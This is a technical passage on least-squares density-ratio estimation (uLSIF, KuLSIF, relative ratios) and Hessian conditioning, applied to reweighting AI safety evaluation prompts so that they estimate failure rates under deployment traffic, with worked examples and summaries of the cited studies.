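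At the minimum the derivative is zero, so Ĥα + λα − ĝ = 0, and the solution is

α̂ = (Ĥ + λI)⁻¹ĝ

where I is the identity matrix. Computing it means solving b linear equations, with no iterative search. The method is general enough that *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) applies least-squares ratio fitting to biased transaction data for Japanese labour statistics.

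Rearranging the same equation shows what the weights achieve:

(1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)h(xᵢ) = ĝ − λα̂

Without a penalty, the weighted evaluation prompts have the same average as the deployment prompts on every basis function. For example, if prompt length is a basis function, the two average lengths match. Statisticians call weights chosen this way balancing weights. Properties outside the basis can remain as unbalanced as before.

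### Category labels as a special case

Suppose each basis function is a category indicator, equal to 1 if the prompt belongs to category k and 0 otherwise. Since no prompt belongs to two categories, Ĥ has the evaluation shares p_k on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while ĝ lists the deployment shares q_k. Each equation then involves a single coefficient, and the solution is

α̂_k = q_k / (p_k + λ)

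The fitted weight for category k is q_k/(p_k + λ). When λ = 0, this is the ordinary post-stratification weight, q_k/p_k. A positive λ multiplies that weight by p_k/(p_k + λ), which makes every weight too small and shrinks the weights of the categories with the fewest evaluation prompts by the largest proportion. The table applies the formula to the worked example, in which the evaluation has 20% benign, 30% borderline and 50% adversarial prompts and the correct weighted failure rate is 0.197%.

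| λ | Benign weight | Borderline weight | Adversarial weight | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.85 | 0.083 | 0.0100 | 0.197% | 0.197% |
| 0.01 | 4.62 | 0.081 | 0.0098 | 0.190% | 0.199% |
| 0.1 | 3.23 | 0.063 | 0.0083 | 0.144% | 0.215% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.019 | 0.0033 | 0.044% | 0.262% |

The penalty biases the two estimates in opposite directions. It shrinks all the weights towards zero, which lowers the plain estimate. The normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights, which corrects their overall size but not their proportions. This estimate rises because the penalty shrinks the weights of benign prompts, which rarely cause failures, by a larger fraction than those of adversarial prompts. A wide gap between the two estimates is a sign that the penalty is affecting the result.

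### Gaussian basis functions

For continuous features such as embedding coordinates, Kanamori and colleagues use Gaussian basis functions, which are bumps centred on particular points:

h_l(x) = exp(−‖φ(x) − c_l‖² / (2σ²))

Here c_l is the centre of the bump and σ is its width, called the kernel width. The bump's height is 1 at the centre, 0.61 one width away, 0.14 two widths away and 0.01 three widths away. An evaluation prompt therefore gets a large weight if it lies close to centres with large coefficients.

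They place the centres on up to 100 randomly chosen deployment prompts. The fitted function needs the most detail where the ratio is largest, which is where deployment prompts are common and evaluation prompts are scarce. Adding centres on the evaluation prompts brought no improvement in their preliminary experiments.

The width strongly affects the estimated ratio. In one simulation with a single feature, P was a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Q was centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 200 points from P and 1,000 from Q, the estimated ratio had sharp false peaks at a width of 0.1 and was too flat at 1.0. Cross-validation selected 0.3, which worked reasonably well.

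Random centres can miss an important kind of prompt when it is rare. In the worked example, 0.5% of deployment prompts are adversarial, so there is a 61% chance that none of 100 random centres falls on one. If none does, and adversarial prompts are far from all others in the feature space, the adversarial prompts in the evaluation get weights close to zero. The estimated failure rate then loses the 0.050 points they should contribute, about a quarter of the total. An analyst can prevent this by deliberately placing some centres on rare kinds of prompt, or by adding category indicators to the basis.

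### Choosing the width and the penalty

The analyst can't choose σ and λ by minimising the fitted objective, because the same prompts would then determine the coefficients and judge them, which favours overfitting. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this. It removes one evaluation prompt xᵢ and one deployment prompt x′ᵢ, refits the weights, and scores the new fit ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ on the removed pair. When n is no larger than m, the average score is

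(1/n) Σ [½ ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾(xᵢ)² − ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾(x′ᵢ)]

Leave-one-out cross-validation normally requires n separate fits for each combination of σ and λ. But removing one prompt changes Ĥ only slightly, and the Sherman–Woodbury–Morrison formula gives the inverse of the changed matrix from the inverse of the original. uLSIF can therefore compute the exact score with about as much computation as a single fit. Kanamori and colleagues used this method to search a grid of nine values each of σ and λ, and kept the pair with the lowest score.

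The score measures the squared error of the weights, which poorly predicts the error in a failure rate. In the worked example, setting the adversarial weight to 0 instead of 0.01 increases the objective by only 0.000025 but removes a quarter of the estimated failure rate. Making the benign weight 5% too small increases the objective by 0.0059, more than 200 times as much, but lowers the estimated failure rate by only 0.005 percentage points. Sampling noise would easily obscure the first change in cross-validation. An adversarial weight is so small that setting it to 0 barely changes the squared error, but it multiplies the highest failure rate in the evaluation.

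The score also leaves out the constant ½E_P[w(x)²], so it can rank settings but doesn't measure the remaining error. A useful extra check is to compare the weighted category shares in the evaluation with the shares in deployment, especially for rare categories.

### The same estimate as a regression

The plain weighted failure rate is (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)yᵢ, where yᵢ is the 0-or-1 grade. Substituting the fitted weights gives

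(1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)yᵢ = α̂ᵀĉ = ĝᵀ(Ĥ + λI)⁻¹ĉ

where ĉ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ)yᵢ is the average of the basis functions multiplied by failure.

Now suppose that another analyst ignores weights altogether and predicts failure from the same basis functions by ridge regression. This means choosing coefficients β to minimise

(1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − βᵀh(xᵢ))² + (λ/2)‖β‖²

The solution is β̂ = (Ĥ + λI)⁻¹ĉ. The second analyst then predicts the chance of failure on each deployment prompt and averages the predictions, which gives

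(1/m) Σ β̂ᵀh(x′ⱼ) = ĝᵀβ̂ = ĝᵀ(Ĥ + λI)⁻¹ĉ

The two analysts get exactly the same number. Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression*, set out this equivalence and trace its history in survey sampling and causal inference. It is a fact of algebra that holds in any dataset, whether or not covariate shift is a reasonable assumption. (Their penalty δ equals nλ in the notation used here.)

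Reweighting with uLSIF makes the same predictions as a linear model of failure, even though it computes the weights without looking at any grades. The analyst can therefore check the estimate by fitting that model and looking at its predictions for different kinds of deployment prompts. If it predicts that harmless recipe requests fail 3% of the time, something is wrong with the features or the penalty, which would be hard to spot in a list of weights.

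The equivalence also explains the table of penalties. When the features are category indicators, the ridge regression predicts each category's failure rate multiplied by p_k/(p_k + λ). A penalty of λ = 0.1 shrinks the benign prediction by a third and the adversarial prediction by a sixth, so the average prediction over deployment falls to 0.144%.

With no penalty, the estimate is accurate in large samples if either the failure rate or the true weight is a linear function of the basis functions, or close to one. In that sense, ordinary least squares is already doubly robust, a result that Bruns-Smith and colleagues credit to a 2007 paper by Robins and colleagues.

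#### Extrapolation and negative weights

Least-squares weights extrapolate beyond the data, as a regression line does. Suppose an evaluation has equal numbers of prompts that evaluators rated at difficulty levels 2, 3 and 4, with failure rates of 1%, 4% and 10%. All deployment prompts are at level 1. The basis functions are a constant and the difficulty level, and the fit has no penalty.

The regression line passes through 5% at level 3 and rises by 4.5 percentage points per level, so it predicts a failure rate of −4% at level 1. The fitted weight is 10 − 3 × difficulty, which gives 4, 1 and −2 for levels 2, 3 and 4, and the weighted failure rate is (4 × 1% + 1 × 4% − 2 × 10%)/3 = −4%. The negative weights on the hardest prompts bring the weighted average difficulty down to 1, even though every evaluation prompt is harder than that. The method therefore returns an estimate even when the evaluation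 and deployment prompts don't overlap at all.

An analyst can force the weights to be non-negative in several ways, and the choice matters:

| Treatment | Weights at levels 2, 3 and 4 | Self-normalised failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, −2 | −4% |
| Set negative weights to zero | 4, 1, 0 | 1.6% |
| Set negative coefficients to zero | 10, 10, 10 | 5% |

The 2009 version of uLSIF sets negative coefficients to zero. In this example, that removes difficulty from the model and returns the raw failure rate. Zeroing coefficients does less damage with Gaussian bumps, because each coefficient affects only nearby prompts. Kanamori and colleagues proved a limit on how far the result can be from LSIF's, a slower method that requires non-negative coefficients during the fit. The limit is tighter for larger penalties and wider bumps. They preferred uLSIF partly because their fast algorithm for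 LSIF accumulated numerical errors.

Truncation makes the estimate look more plausible without adding any information about easy prompts. The analyst should therefore check which prompts have negative weights before truncating. Bruns-Smith and colleagues show that when the fit itself requires non-negative weights, the estimate equals an unpenalised regression on only the prompts with positive weights, applied to the weighted averages of the basis functions. The other graded prompts have no influence on the estimate.

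#### When the two calculations differ

Truncation breaks the exact equivalence with the original ridge regression. Self-normalisation usually does too, unless the basis includes a constant whose coefficient is not penalised. The weights then average exactly 1 over the evaluation sample, so normalising them changes nothing. With the constant unpenalised, a very large penalty on the other coefficients gives every prompt a weight of 1, and the estimate is the raw failure rate. In the table of penalties, a very large penalty would instead send every weight to zero. *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* (2026) leaves the constant unpenalised when it uses ridge regression to adjust an existing set of weights, and the adjusted weights remain normalised.

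The equivalence also requires the analyst to fit the weights and compute the weighted failure rate on the same evaluation prompts. If the analyst fits the weights on one half of the evaluation and applies them to the other, the weighted failure rate only approximately equals the result of a single regression.

Combining the weights with a separate model of failure adds less than one might expect when both are linear in the same basis functions. The combined estimate starts with the regression's prediction and adds a weighted average of its errors:

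ĝᵀβ̂ + (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)(yᵢ − β̂ᵀh(xᵢ))

Bruns-Smith and colleagues prove that the combined estimate equals the prediction of a single linear regression whose coefficients combine β̂ with those of an unpenalised regression. In the worked example, with λ = 0.1 for both models, either model alone gives 0.144% and the combined estimate is 0.182%, compared with the correct value of 0.197%. The combined estimate recovers most of what the penalty removed, but it still misses any curve that the basis functions can't represent.

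They also warn against choosing the penalty only by how well the weights balance the features. In their reanalysis of a well-known dataset on job training, cross-validation set the penalty to zero, which reduced the whole procedure to ordinary unpenalised regression. Their simulations include cases where that is far from the best choice. Theory and simulations on 36 artificial data sources instead supported using the same penalty for the weights and the failure model.

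### The kernel version

With a fixed number of basis functions, the fitted ratio may never reach the true one, however many prompts the analyst collects. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2011), in *Statistical analysis of kernel-based least-squares density-ratio estimation*, remove this limit with a kernel version, KuLSIF. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two prompts, for instance with a Gaussian bump. KuLSIF searches a large class of functions built from such bumps, known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and its penalty discourages functions that vary sharply. The solution places a bump on every prompt in both samples:

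ŵ(z) = (1/(mλ)) Σ k(z, x′ⱼ) + Σ ᾱᵢ k(z, xᵢ)

((1/n)K₁₁ + λI) ᾱ = −(1/(nmλ)) K₁₂1

K₁₁ contains the similarities among evaluation prompts, K₁₂ contains those between evaluation and deployment prompts, and 1 is a column of ones. The bumps on deployment prompts all have the same known height, so only the n coefficients ᾱᵢ need computing. Each equals −ŵ(xᵢ)/(nλ). Deployment prompts therefore raise the weights of prompts that resemble them, and evaluation prompts lower the weights of prompts near them, until the two effects balance. The regression equivalence still holds, with kernel ridge regression in place of ordinary ridge regression.

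Kanamori and colleagues prove that KuLSIF converges to the true ratio if λ shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate as the samples grow. With a Gaussian kernel, the typical error of the weights over evaluation prompts can fall almost as fast as 1/√min(n, m), the usual rate for a model with a fixed number of parameters. At that rate, halving the error takes roughly four times as many prompts in both samples. The rate depends on the smaller sample, so even millions of deployment prompts don't make up for a small evaluation.

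The result assumes that the features lie in a compact domain, meaning a closed region of limited size, and that the true ratio belongs to the class of functions being searched. Ratios in that class can't grow without limit, but the ratio of two bell curves with different means keeps rising in one direction. The simulated embedding coordinates that differed by 0.3 standard deviations therefore violate the second assumption. Real embeddings often have a fixed length, which satisfies the first assumption, but nobody can check the second from samples alone.

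Convergence of the weights is also a weak guarantee when failures are rare. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the weights over P, then the error it causes in the failure rate is at most

ε · √E_P[f(x)²]

In the worked example, the square root is 0.072. Even with ε as small as 0.1, the formula allows an error of 0.72 percentage points, more than three times the true rate of 0.197%. The actual error is usually smaller because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

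### Other ways to estimate the ratio

The main alternatives to uLSIF differ in what they minimise and what they return:

| Method | What it minimises | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| uLSIF | Squared error of the weights over evaluation prompts | A function, which may be negative before truncation |
| Kernel mean matching | Distance between the average kernel features of weighted evaluation prompts and deployment prompts | Weights for the evaluation prompts only |
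| KLIEP | Kullback–Leibler divergence between q(x) and ŵ(x)p(x) | A non-negative function that averages 1 over evaluation prompts |
| Logistic regression | Error in predicting which sample a prompt came from | A positive function |

Logistic regression gives a ratio because a prompt that is common in deployment is more likely to have come from the deployment sample. The weight is (n/m) times the predicted odds that the prompt came from that sample. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) derives least-squares fitting, KLIEP and the logistic regression loss from one general formula, and each uses a different measure of error.

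The choice of error measure affects how a fit weights rare prompts. KLIEP maximises the average logarithm of the weight over deployment prompts, and the logarithm of a number close to zero is large and negative. A fit therefore scores badly if it gives almost no weight to adversarial prompts that appear in the deployment sample. Squared error hardly penalises this mistake, so KLIEP may suit safety evaluations better, although the experiments here didn't test that.

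Kernel mean matching is closely related to least squares. Its objective is half the squared length of the derivative of the KuLSIF objective, so minimizing it means finding where that derivative is zero. When both methods use the same penalty and return a function, they have the same solution, but KuLSIF is much faster to compute. On a dataset with about 3,000 points in one sample and 6,000 in the other, Kanamori and colleagues solved KuLSIF's equations in 17 seconds, while this version of kernel mean matching took 29 minutes. Kernel mean matching also lacks a sound way to choose the kernel width by cross-validation, because changing the width changes the scale of the error.

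#### Accuracy and run time

In the 2009 paper, Kanamori and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated data with a known ratio. P and Q were bell curves in up to 20 dimensions, and their means differed in only one dimension. With 100 points from P and 1,000 from Q, the error from estimating the densities separately rose sharply as dimensions were added. Kernel mean matching also did badly, because the usual rule of thumb for the kernel width gave a poor value. uLSIF, KLIEP and logistic regression were much more accurate. uLSIF was about five times as fast as logistic regression when the time for cross-validation was included.

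They then trained prediction models with the weights on nine standard datasets, using 100 labelled training points and 500 unlabelled points from the shifted distribution. The table shows the average error relative to training without weights and the computing time relative to uLSIF.

| Method | Relative error | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 | – |
| Separate densities | 1.07 | 0.82 |
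| Kernel mean matching | 1.17 | 3.50 |
| Logistic regression | 1.07 | 3.27 |
| KLIEP | 0.94 | 2.23 |
| uLSIF | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The average gain from uLSIF was only 4%, and on three of the nine datasets it did slightly worse than training without weights. Three of the other methods made predictions worse on average. These experiments tested weighted training, not failure rate estimation, and none of the datasets contained failures as rare as those in a safety evaluation. The results support uLSIF as a fast method with competitive accuracy, but they don't show that it reliably improves on training without weights.

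The 2011 experiments are a reason to prefer least squares when the two samples are far apart. On datasets whose two classes were easy to separate, the accuracy of logistic regression depended heavily on how much the researchers mixed the classes, while KuLSIF's error stayed moderate across a wide range of mixtures. When the two samples came from nearly the same distribution, cross-validated logistic regression was the most accurate.

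Speed matters less for a safety evaluation than it did in these comparisons, since generating and grading thousands of responses usually takes far longer than fitting the weights. A fast fit still helps an analyst who wants to repeat it with many sets of features. More flexible models have no closed-form solution. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), for example, keeps the least-squares objective but replaces the sum of basis functions with a neural network and adds constraints on the calibration and size of the weights.

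### Relative ratios

All these methods struggle when the true ratio is very large for some prompts. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, replace it with a relative ratio, which compares deployment with a mixture of deployment and evaluation:

w_ρ(x) = q(x) / (ρq(x) + (1 − ρ)p(x))

The mixing proportion ρ lies between 0 and 1. However rare a prompt is in the evaluation, w_ρ(x) can't exceed 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.1 no true relative weight is above 10. Yamada and colleagues' method, RuLSIF, has the same closed form and ĝ as uLSIF. It changes only Ĥ, which becomes a mixture of two averages of h(x)h(x)ᵀ, with a share ρ from deployment prompts and 1 − ρ from evaluation prompts. Setting ρ = 0 gives uLSIF. They show that the lower maximum weight improves the guaranteed convergence speed for measuring how different two distributions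 are.

The relative ratio biases estimates of the failure rate because its weights turn an average over the mixture into an average over Q, but the graded prompts come only from P. In the worked example, exact relative weights with ρ = 0.5 are 1.66 for benign prompts, 0.154 for borderline ones and 0.020 for adversarial ones. The self-normalised failure rate is 0.579%, nearly three times the correct value, because adversarial prompts make up 2.6% of the weighted sample instead of 0.5%. With ρ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.246%, still a quarter too high. More prompts would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

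The bias disappears if the graded prompts actually come from the mixture. For example, if randomly chosen deployment prompts made up 10% of the evaluation, the relative ratio with ρ = 0.1 would be the correct weight, and no weight would exceed 10.

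## What the conditioning of the Hessian shows and what it misses

To fit the weights, an analyst solves a system of linear equations. The condition number, κ, is the standard measure of how much small errors in the inputs to such a system can grow in the answer. For uLSIF, it describes the matrix Ĥ + λI, which is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the fitting objective. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama compared several ratio estimators by their κ in *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* (2009) and revised the analysis in *Computational complexity of kernel-based density-ratio estimation* (2012). Their results help in choosing a solver but are much less useful for judging a failure rate, because a fit with a small κ can still be badly wrong.

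### How κ bounds the error

An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. Each eigenvector of Ĥ gives the weights for a combination of basis functions, and its eigenvalue is the mean square of that combination over the evaluation prompts. A small eigenvalue therefore means that the combination is close to zero for almost every evaluation prompt. This happens when two basis functions are nearly identical, so their difference is close to zero, or when a basis function is large only for a kind of prompt that the evaluation rarely includes.

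The condition number of a symmetric positive definite matrix A is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, so it is never below 1. If small errors δA and δb enter the system Ax = b, the solution changes by δx, where

‖δx‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ(A) / (1 − κ(A)‖δA‖/‖A‖) · (‖δA‖/‖A‖ + ‖δb‖/‖b‖)

provided that κ(A)‖δA‖/‖A‖ is below 1. When A has almost no error, the relative error in the solution is at most κ times the relative error in b.

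For example, suppose two features measure a prompt's length, one in words and one in characters. The analyst scales both to a mean square of 1 over evaluation prompts, and their average product is 0.99. Ĥ then has 1 on its diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, and κ is 199. If both features average 1 in deployment, the unpenalised coefficients are about 0.50 each. If sampling noise moves those averages to 1.01 and 0.99, the coefficients become 1.50 and −0.50. This 1% change in ĝ changes the coefficients by 199%, the most the bound allows.

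The weights change much less than the coefficients. The two features are nearly equal for most evaluation prompts, so adding 1 to one coefficient and subtracting 1 from the other almost cancels out. The root-mean-square change in the weights is 0.14, or 14% of their size. Without a penalty, the relative error in the weights is at most √κ = √199 ≈ 14 times the relative error in ĝ.

κ also limits the speed of iterative solvers, which start from a guess and improve it step by step. In steepest descent, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the solution by up to (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so cutting the distance tenfold can take about 1.15κ steps, or 229 in this example. The conjugate gradient method has √κ in place of κ, which reduces the number to about 16.

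Preconditioning, a change of variables made before solving, can lower κ. But the ideal change requires knowing the Hessian at the solution, and computing it is unstable when κ is large. Kanamori and colleagues show that a change of variables with a condition number of at most C can divide κ by at most C². If C is 1,000, a κ of 1.7 billion can fall no lower than 1,700.

### Three objectives with one solution

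KuLSIF has an unknown coefficient for every evaluation prompt, so an evaluation with 1,000 prompts gives a Hessian with 1,000 eigenvalues. Many of these are close to zero if the prompts resemble each other. Putting the known form of the solution into the KuLSIF objective leaves a function of the n coefficients α:

½ αᵀ((1/n)K₁₁² + λK₁₁)α + (1/(nmλ)) 1ᵀK₂₁K₁₁α

Here K₂₁ is K₁₂ with its rows and columns swapped. When the analyst sets the derivative to zero, every term contains a factor of K₁₁. Cancelling it leaves the linear equation for ᾱ, which is also the condition for minimising a simpler function:

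½ αᵀ((1/n)K₁₁ + λI)α + (1/(nmλ)) 1ᵀK₂₁α

Kanamori and colleagues call this version reduced KuLSIF. They also study inductive kernel mean matching, the variant that returns a function and has the same solution as KuLSIF. All three Hessians have the same eigenvectors as K₁₁, so their eigenvalues are easy to compare. If t is an eigenvalue of K₁₁, the corresponding eigenvalues are:

| Method | Hessian | Eigenvalue |
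|---|---|---|
| Reduced KuLSIF | K₁₁/n + λI | t/n + λ |
| KuLSIF | K₁₁²/n + λK₁₁ | t(t/n + λ) |
| Inductive kernel mean matching | K₁₁³/n² + 2λK₁₁²/n + λ²K₁₁ | t(t/n + λ)² |

Each eigenvalue grows with t, so κ for KuLSIF is κ(K₁₁) times κ for the reduced form, and κ for inductive kernel mean matching is larger again by the same factor as the reduced form's κ. This gives the ordering

κ(reduced KuLSIF) ≤ κ(K₁₁) ≤ κ(KuLSIF) ≤ κ(inductive kernel mean matching)

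K₁₁ itself is the Hessian of the original kernel mean matching.

The penalty prevents very small eigenvalues only in the reduced form. With a Gaussian kernel, t is never larger than n, so κ for the reduced form is at most 1 + 1/λ. In the other two forms, the extra factor of t makes the smallest eigenvalue tiny whenever K₁₁ has a tiny eigenvalue. If two evaluation prompts have identical features, K₁₁ has a zero eigenvalue and κ is infinite for both of these forms, while the reduced form still has a unique solution.

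### The min-max theorem

KuLSIF belongs to a larger family of methods that minimise

(1/n) Σ ψ(w(xᵢ)) − (1/m) Σ w(x′ⱼ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

for some convex function ψ. KuLSIF uses ψ(z) = z²/2, and another choice gives a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (For losses other than squared error, the density ratio is ψ′(w), the derivative of ψ at the fitted value.) The Hessian for any member of the family is

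(1/n)K₁₁DK₁₁ + λK₁₁

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the second derivative of ψ at each fitted value. For squared error, every diagonal entry is 1. For the Kullback–Leibler loss, the entry for a prompt is its squared weight when the fit is exact. In the worked example with benign, borderline and adversarial prompts, these entries would range from 0.0001 for adversarial prompts to 23.5 for benign ones.

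By the min-max theorem, squared error has the smallest worst-case κ, where the worst case is taken over all functions in the class. To put the losses on the same scale, Kanamori and colleagues require them to have equal curvature where the density ratio is 1. Squared error has the same κ for every function, so that κ is also its worst case. With a sufficiently flexible kernel, the class contains functions arbitrarily close to the constant one that gives a ratio of 1. At that constant, every loss has the same Hessian as squared error, so no loss can have a lower worst case.

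The theorem doesn't guarantee that squared error has the lowest κ on every dataset. For typical cases, Kanamori and colleagues give an upper limit on κ that holds with high probability in large samples. The limit is κ(K₁₁)(1 + 1/λ) for squared error and may grow without bound for the Kullback–Leibler loss, but comparing upper limits doesn't settle which κ is smaller. They also prove that squared error is the only loss in the family with a reduced form if the reduction must multiply the derivative by a fixed matrix, a restriction they describe as rather strict.

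### The simulations

To measure κ, Kanamori and colleagues drew equal numbers of points from two 10-dimensional normal distributions, P and Q. P was centred on zero, and Q was shifted from it by 0.2 or 0.5 in every coordinate. They used Gaussian kernels with widths of 2 and 4, and reduced the penalty as the sample size grew. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

| Hessian | Width 2, n = 500 | Width 4, n = 100 | Width 4, n = 500 |
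|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced KuLSIF | 73 | 55 | 270 |
| K₁₁ | 1.0 × 10⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁶ |
| KuLSIF | 7.5 × 10⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| Kullback–Leibler, shift of 0.2 | 9.2 × 10⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁹ |
| Kullback–Leibler, shift of 0.5 | 3.1 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Inductive kernel mean matching | 5.5 × 10⁷ | 9.6 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10¹¹ |

(The paper gives the penalty as λ = n^−0.9, which should produce a κ of about 150 for the reduced form in the last column. The published values fit a penalty close to n^−0.99, so the exponent may be a misprint. The ordering is the same with either.)

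The median distance between points is a common choice of width. Here it is close to 4, which gives much larger condition numbers than a width of 2 because wider bumps overlap more and come closer to duplicating each other. Very narrow bumps cause a different problem in uLSIF and LSIF, because a bump centred on a deployment prompt may cover almost no evaluation prompts. In a small simulation by Kanamori and colleagues with a single feature, the LSIF coefficients added up to tens of millions at a width of 0.1 when the penalty was close to zero, compared with about 14 at a width of 0.3.

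The solver tests used the larger shift, and the table gives averages over 50 runs. The iterative solver was BFGS, which builds up an approximation to the Hessian.

| Method | Steps, n = m = 1,000 | Seconds | Steps, n = m = 6,000 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced KuLSIF | 23 | 1.4 | 31 | 72 |
| KuLSIF | 38 | 2.3 | 47 | 108 |
| Inductive kernel mean matching | 454 | 52 | 373 | 1,092 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 329 | 28 | 669 | 2,719 |
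| Linear equation, solved directly | – | 0.5 | – | 87 |

The step counts roughly follow the order of the condition numbers but differ far less. At n = 500 and width 4, κ for KuLSIF is six million times κ for the reduced form, yet in these tests BFGS needed only about 1.6 times as many steps. Steepest descent, which doesn't use curvature, was more sensitive to conditioning. With 700 points in each sample, Kanamori and colleagues report 49 steps for the reduced form and 640 for KuLSIF, while the Kullback–Leibler method reached the limit of 4,000. Stopping rules also narrow the gap, because directions with tiny eigenvalues barely affect the objective, and a solver can stop once the objective has nearly stopped falling.

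The order also reversed on five standard datasets where m was much smaller than n. KuLSIF needed fewer steps than its reduced form on all five, for example 13 against 22 with 3,850 points in one sample and 203 in the other. The penalty in these tests depended on the size of the smaller sample, so it was large relative to n, which lowers κ for every method. With balanced samples, the reduced form needed the fewest steps on all five datasets as long as the two distributions differed clearly.

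For an evaluation with a thousand prompts, solving the equation directly takes half a second, so κ has little practical effect on speed.

### The same weights at any κ

Reduced KuLSIF, KuLSIF and inductive kernel mean matching all return the same weights, and so the same estimated failure rate, but their condition numbers in the simulation were 270, 1.7 billion and 460 billion. The condition number κ therefore depends partly on how the analyst formulates the problem, which doesn't affect how good the weights are.

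A change of units can alter κ. Suppose the basis consists of a constant and the prompt's length in thousands of characters, minus its average, with a standard deviation of 1. Ĥ is then the identity matrix and κ is 1. If length is measured in single characters instead, its standard deviation is 1,000 and κ is a million. The weights are identical in both cases unless the fit includes a penalty, in which case they differ because λ shrinks the length coefficient far less when length is measured in single characters.

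### No deployment data in the matrix

The least-squares Hessian is an average over evaluation prompts only. In the simulation, increasing Q's distance from P from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplied κ for the Kullback–Leibler loss by about five but didn't change κ for either form of KuLSIF. The min-max theorem relies on the Hessian not depending on the ratio, which also means that an analyst can't use KuLSIF's κ to detect a large shift.

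With category indicators, κ in the worked example is 2.5, the largest evaluation share (50%) divided by the smallest (20%). This is an excellent condition number, but it would be the same if deployment prompts were all benign or all adversarial. It also does not reflect that half of the weighted failure rate depends on benign failures too rare to appear in the evaluation.

uLSIF with Gaussian bumps is a partial exception, because Kanamori and colleagues place the centres on deployment prompts. If some of those prompts are unlike anything in the evaluation, their bumps are close to zero for all evaluation prompts, and Ĥ has eigenvalues close to zero. But overlapping bumps produce small eigenvalues too, so a large κ doesn't tell the analyst which of the two has happened.

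### Rounding error and sampling error

Double precision stores a number to about 16 significant digits, with a relative rounding error of up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Single precision stores about seven digits, with an error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the rounding error by the condition number κ gives a rough limit on the relative error in the coefficients. At n = 500 and width 4, the limit in double precision is 0.00002% for KuLSIF and 0.005% for inductive kernel mean matching, both too small to matter in a failure rate.

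In single precision, the limit for KuLSIF is about 10,000%, so the result may not have a single correct digit. The limit for the reduced form is only 0.002%. Neural network software often works in single precision or lower, and an analyst who computes embeddings with it may also use it to fit the weights. Converting the numbers to double precision before building the matrices takes very little extra computation.

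Sampling error is much larger than either kind of rounding error, and changing the precision or solver doesn't reduce it. With 1,000 deployment prompts, an average in ĝ typically has an error of about 3% of the feature's standard deviation, which is hundreds of trillions of times the rounding error in double precision.

### Noise along each eigendirection

How much this noise matters depends on its direction. Let μ_k be the k-th eigenvalue of Ĥ, and let v_k be the variance of the noise in ĝ along the corresponding eigenvector. Solving the equations divides the noise by μ_k + λ, so the variance of the fitted coefficient in that direction is v_k/(μ_k + λ)². A change of 1 in this coefficient changes the weights by a mean square of μ_k over the evaluation prompts. On average, direction k therefore adds

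μ_k v_k / (μ_k + λ)²

to the squared error of the weights. The formula treats the evaluation sample as fixed and counts only the noise from the deployment sample.

v_k is the variance of the k-th combination of basis functions among deployment prompts, divided by m. If Q resembles P, that variance is at most about μ_k, and the direction adds no more than about 1/m to the squared error, however small μ_k is. With 100 basis functions and 10,000 deployment prompts, the total is at most about 0.01, a typical error of 0.1 in a weight. This holds even if κ is in the billions.

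The error is much larger when deployment prompts vary in a direction where evaluation prompts hardly do. Suppose μ_k = 0.001, the deployment variance in that direction is 0.25, and there are 1,000 deployment prompts and no penalty. The direction then adds 0.25 to the squared error, 250 times as much as it would if Q resembled P, even though Ĥ and κ are the same in both cases.

An analyst can find such directions by dividing each combination's mean square over deployment prompts by μ_k. A quotient in the hundreds means that the weights in that direction depend on very few evaluation prompts. The density ratio can also become very large in these directions. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), which studies least-squares and logistic fits without assuming an upper limit on the ratio, identifies the ratio's tail as crucial for controlling error under covariate shift.

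A poorly determined direction may not make the estimated failure rate any less accurate. The plain estimate is also a regression prediction, so noise along a direction changes the estimate by the noise times that direction's regression coefficient. If failure is unrelated to the direction, the true coefficient is zero.

The formula also shows when deployment noise matters. Kanamori and colleagues' result for uLSIF's expected error in large samples assumes that m grows faster than n², which makes deployment noise negligible compared with evaluation noise. For 1,000 evaluation prompts, n² is a million. A developer may have that much recent traffic, but WildChat contains only about a million queries in total.

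### A lower κ and a worse estimate

The usual way to lower the condition number κ is to raise the ridge penalty, which adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Suppose an evaluation was written when most people asked a chatbot single questions, and users have since begun to send many agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over a series of steps.

| Category | Share of evaluation | Share of deployment | Failure rate |
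|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 89.9% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Long documents | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Agent tasks | 0.1% | 50% | 5% |

The raw failure rate is 0.195% and the true deployment failure rate is 2.73%. With category indicators as the basis functions, the eigenvalues of Ĥ are the evaluation shares, so without a penalty the condition number κ is 899. The next table uses the exact shares, so none of the differences come from sampling noise.

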